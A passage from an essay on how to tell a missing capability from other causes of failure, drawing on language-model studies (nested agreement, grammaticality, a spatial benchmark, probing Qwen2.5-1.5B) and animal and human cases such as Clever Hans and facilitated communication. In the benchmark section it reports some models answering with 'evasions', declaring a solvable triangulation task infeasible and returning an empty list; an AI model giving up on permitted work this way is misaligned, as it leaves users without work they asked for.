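To make up for this, Lampinen tested two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and put two or eight example sentences in the prompt. As Lappin (2026) recounts in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, with two examples the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved further with eight examples. The two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions people had received. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results and found that people may not have beaten chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them.

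Two example sentences should hardly have helped models that couldn't track nested agreement, because nobody could learn the system from so few. The examples might still have taught a shortcut, such as making the verb agree with the second noun. The evidence against a shortcut is that the examples helped even when their structure and vocabulary differed from those of the test sentences, and that the models, as Millière and Rathkopf note, also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people. The Chinchilla models were much larger than GPT-2, so size may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but it doesn't explain why eight examples helped more than two.

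Lampinen's result removes the evidence that people are better at this task than language models, but it doesn't show that the two process such sentences alike. The students couldn't look back at earlier words, while a Transformer has access to the whole sentence so far. An experimenter could let people reread the sentence to test whether their errors come from limited memory.

### When one task gives 95 per cent and another 24

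Testing a capability in several formats works well if the formats make different demands. A missing capability should cause failure in all of them, but an obstacle only in the formats that share it. Bitterman used the same reasoning in systematic variation.

In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical, covering eight kinds of construction. The models did only slightly better than chance and tended to say yes. Jennifer Hu and colleagues then compared the probabilities that models gave to the same sentences in matched pairs. According to Millière, the models now did almost perfectly on most constructions. The exception was centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. The models still did poorly on those sentences in the new format, but people were also near chance on them, and nobody takes that as evidence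 that people don't know the grammar of their own language.

Dentella and others objected that the second measure is unfair, because no one can directly measure the probability a person gives to a sentence. This objection matters if the aim is to rank people and models, but much less if the aim is to find out whether a model distinguishes good sentences from bad ones.

In the animal studies that Loyant and colleagues reviewed, scores differed widely between tasks that supposedly measure the same ability. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then has to do the same with a transparent tube instead of bumping into the side. In the A-not-B task, it must stop searching where it found food before. In the swing door task, food sits behind one of two doors, and pushing that door knocks the food out of reach, so the animal has to open the other door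 and reach round. Great apes scored close to the maximum on the first two tasks but averaged 24.19 per cent on the swing door task.

The averages refute the conclusion that great apes can't control their impulses, which someone might have drawn from the swing door results alone. They pool several species and studies, so they don't show how any one ape did on all three tasks. They also don't explain the low swing door score. The food behind the door may be more tempting, or the apes may not understand what the door will do. A matched control with opaque doors would keep the mechanism but hide the food.

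Crows and parrots had failed the A-not-B task, which could mean that they lacked inhibition or that they had trouble following a person's hands. To separate these explanations, Sarah Jelbert and colleagues trained some New Caledonian crows to follow food as a person moved it, and gave others an unrelated choice task that also required inhibition. The crows that had practised following the food were more likely to pass the A-not-B task, and did about as well as monkeys and apes. If a lack of inhibition had caused the earlier failures, this practice should not have made the difference.

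Agreement between formats can also be misleading. Scores on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks were correlated across 36 species, but a later analysis of individual animals found no correlation. Some of the tasks are also unreliable. For example, North Island robins that did well on the cylinder task one year did not necessarily do well the next. If two tests are barely correlated, an animal that fails both may have failed them for different reasons.

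### Difficulty and error patterns

Making the questions harder in small steps can help testers tell a missing capability from other causes of failure. If the capability is missing, the subject should fail from the easiest question that requires it onward. If memory or answer length is the problem, the subject should pass the short versions and fail the long ones. Infants showed this pattern when Diamond made them wait longer before reaching. If the subject can't produce the answer format, it should fail at every level.

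A tester can also vary the suspected obstacle. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, Vira and Harris (2026) tested three models on 285 geometry, construction and planning problems. On the geometry problems, GPT-5.2 scored 4 per cent with a limit of 1,024 output tokens, 76 per cent with 32,768 and 73 per cent with 65,536. The tight limit evidently caused most of the failures at 1,024 tokens. Doubling the limit from 32,768 brought no gain, so the remaining failures probably had another cause.

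All three models did best on the geometry problems and worst on planning, which Vira and Harris interpret as a real difference in difficulty. But the groups contain different kinds of problem, so the decline may not have one cause. A cleaner design would test longer versions of a single puzzle, as the Tower of Hanoi experiments did. Even then, the easiest version may have a shortcut that lets a model solve it without the capability, so an absent capability would look like one that fades with difficulty.

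Errors can rule out some explanations for a failure. A model that guesses between two answers should score about 50 per cent. GPT-2 scored well below that on the inner verb when its subject was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". It preferred "hold", so it wasn't guessing. It also didn't always prefer plural verbs, since it scored above chance when all the nouns were singular. The plural nouns seem to have interfered with the singular one, which means the model registered number but didn't reliably connect it to the right verb.

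Vira and Harris had another language model sort the failed answers by type. Without tools, 68 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were "local-only", meaning that each part looked plausible but the whole broke a rule of the problem. For GPT-5.2, 68 per cent were evasions. For example, one model that was asked to divide a set of points into triangles declared the task infeasible and returned an empty list. Local-only failures are much better evidence of a limit on spatial reasoning than evasions are, because an empty answer contains no attempt to assess.

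However, these labels need checking. In the triangle problem, the evasion category also included answers that software couldn't read, so it combined giving up with formatting failures. The sorting model had to assign exactly one cause to each failure, and it had no access to Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Error patterns are also easy to explain after the fact. A tester can reduce this problem by predicting, before looking at the answers, which errors each explanation would produce.

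When the three models could run code, their scores on the triangle problem rose by 36 to 56 percentage points. A library function does the calculation, so the gain shows that the models could find and use that function. It is very weak evidence about whether they could reason about the points themselves.

### Clever Hans and the typed messages

An easier test can create a false success by supplying the answer. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, presented a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, read and tell the time, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts investigated Hans in 1904 and found no trickery, and other people could get correct answers from him when von Osten was away.

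The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer. When the questioner had seen the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly 98 per cent of the time. When nobody present had seen it, he was right 8 per cent of the time. Hans also usually failed when large blinkers stopped him from seeing a questioner who knew the answer. The card, the tapping and the reward were the same whether or not the questioner knew the number, so the format can't explain the drop in his score.

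Pfungst eventually saw that Hans was responding to people's small movements. They leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and when it reached the right number of taps, they relaxed and raised their heads very slightly without realising it. Pfungst could make Hans start and stop by making these movements on purpose. He also took the horse's part, tapping with his hand while other people thought of a number, and could usually tell from their movements when to stop.

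These trials are strong evidence that Hans had not learned arithmetic despite years of lessons. They are weaker evidence of what he could have learned because, like the pigeons that memorised arrangements of shapes, he had an easier way to get his reward and no reason to look for another. Pfungst also did not test whether horses can tell two apples from three.

Facilitated communication did more harm. In this method, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who can't speak while that person types. It spread in the United States in the early 1990s, when people whom doctors had considered severely intellectually disabled suddenly seemed to write fluent sentences. Supporters argued that earlier tests had measured a difficulty with movement, not a lack of language. This hypothesis was reasonable, and a similar one has proved correct for some patients with brain injuries.

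In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested facilitated communication with 12 autistic people and nine helpers. Each autistic person saw a picture and then typed its name with a helper's support. The helper saw the same picture, a different one, or none, and neither could see what the other was shown. The pairs typed correct answers only when both had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, they never typed what the autistic person had seen, and they sometimes typed what the helper had seen. Other controlled tests had the same outcome. The helpers were writing the messages, in most cases without knowing it.

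Supporters replied that testing made the typists anxious or that the typists had trouble finding words. Anxiety might explain a missing answer, but not how someone types the name of a picture that only the helper has seen. By then, typed messages had led to accusations of sexual abuse against parents and carers, and some families had been separated. The experiments show that these messages were not evidence that the disabled people had language, but they don't show that those people lacked it. Some people who can't speak do learn to type with nobody touching them.

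Testers can use the same design with a language model by giving it a hint that points to the wrong answer. If the model follows the wrong hint as readily as the right one, its correct answers with the right hint came from the hint.

### Rhesus monkeys and false beliefs

For some years, the evidence that rhesus monkeys don't understand false beliefs looked strong. In 2011 Drew Marticorena and colleagues adapted the looking test that Onishi and Baillargeon had used with infants. Monkeys watched a person see an object go into one of two boxes, and looked longer if she then reached into the other box. But when the object moved without her seeing, the monkeys looked about equally long whichever box she reached into. They seemed to have no expectation about what someone with a false belief would do.

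The monkeys passed when the person knew where the object was. This condition is a good matched control because it used the same boxes, the same kind of person and the same measure. To pass it, the monkeys must have been paying attention and expected people to search where they had seen things go. In other experiments, rhesus monkeys preferred to steal food from a person who couldn't see it. The monkeys therefore failed only when the task required them to track a person's false belief.

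In 2014, Alia Martin and Laurie Santos used a different test, which didn't require monkeys to predict anybody's behaviour. The monkeys and a person watched an apple move between two boxes, and the experimenters hid some of the movements from one or the other. One box then turned out to be empty. The monkeys looked longer when this contradicted what they themselves had seen, so the test again included something they could do. What the person had seen made no difference to how long they looked.

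But both experiments measured how long monkeys looked after an event, so the same obstacle may have affected both. In 2020 Takuya Hayashi and colleagues measured where macaques looked before a person acted, as Krupenye's team had done with apes. The monkeys tended to look towards where the person wrongly believed something to be. When the researchers temporarily silenced neurons in part of the frontal cortex, this tendency disappeared, although the monkeys could still follow moving objects and remember where they had gone.

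This seriously challenges the claim that monkeys can't represent false beliefs, but it doesn't settle the question, because few animals took part and the doubts about looking tests with children and apes apply here too. The earlier studies still support the narrower claim that rhesus monkeys don't use another's false belief in those two looking tests, but they no longer justify much confidence that no test could reveal such an ability.

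### Two failed logins or three

An informal experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, found what looks like the absence of a capability inside the network. The model read about 4,000 invented records of login sessions. Three failed attempts locked an account, but the third produced the same error message as the first two, so counting the failures was the only way to tell that the account was locked. The experiment then tested whether a probe could predict the account's state from the model's activations.

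The probe was right 88.6 per cent of the time overall, compared with 76.9 per cent for a classifier that used only the words of the record. Where the order of events mattered, the probe scored 80.8 per cent, while no method that ignored the order could have exceeded 60.4 per cent. As controls, these results show that the probe could recover information the model had computed from the sequence.

It could not distinguish "two failures" from "locked". In cases that could not be solved by simply counting events, it scored 50.8 per cent, about chance. No layer of the network did meaningfully better, and stating the rule in the prompt raised the score only to 56 per cent.

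The errors are consistent with the model having kept no count of failures. The probe recognised the state 82 per cent of the time immediately after a second failed attempt, but only 10 per cent of the time after five to eight uneventful steps, when it mostly predicted "locked". For accounts that really were locked, its recognition rate rose from 59 to 96 per cent. The prediction seems to have depended on elapsed time rather than the number of failures. Two new probes, trained on separate halves of the data, agreed on only 34 per cent of the cases the first probe had got wrong. They should have agreed more often if the model had stored a definite but mistaken count.

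This is good evidence that the activations at those points contained no count that a simple probe could detect. It doesn't show that the model can't count to three, because the model only read the records and never had to answer a question about them. A Transformer can look back over the text when it is asked a question, so it might count the failed attempts then without having kept a running total. The researcher planned to give the model a task that would encourage it to use a locked account, but did not run that test. A simpler test would be to ask the model how many attempts had failed, using an account with only one failed attempt as the control.
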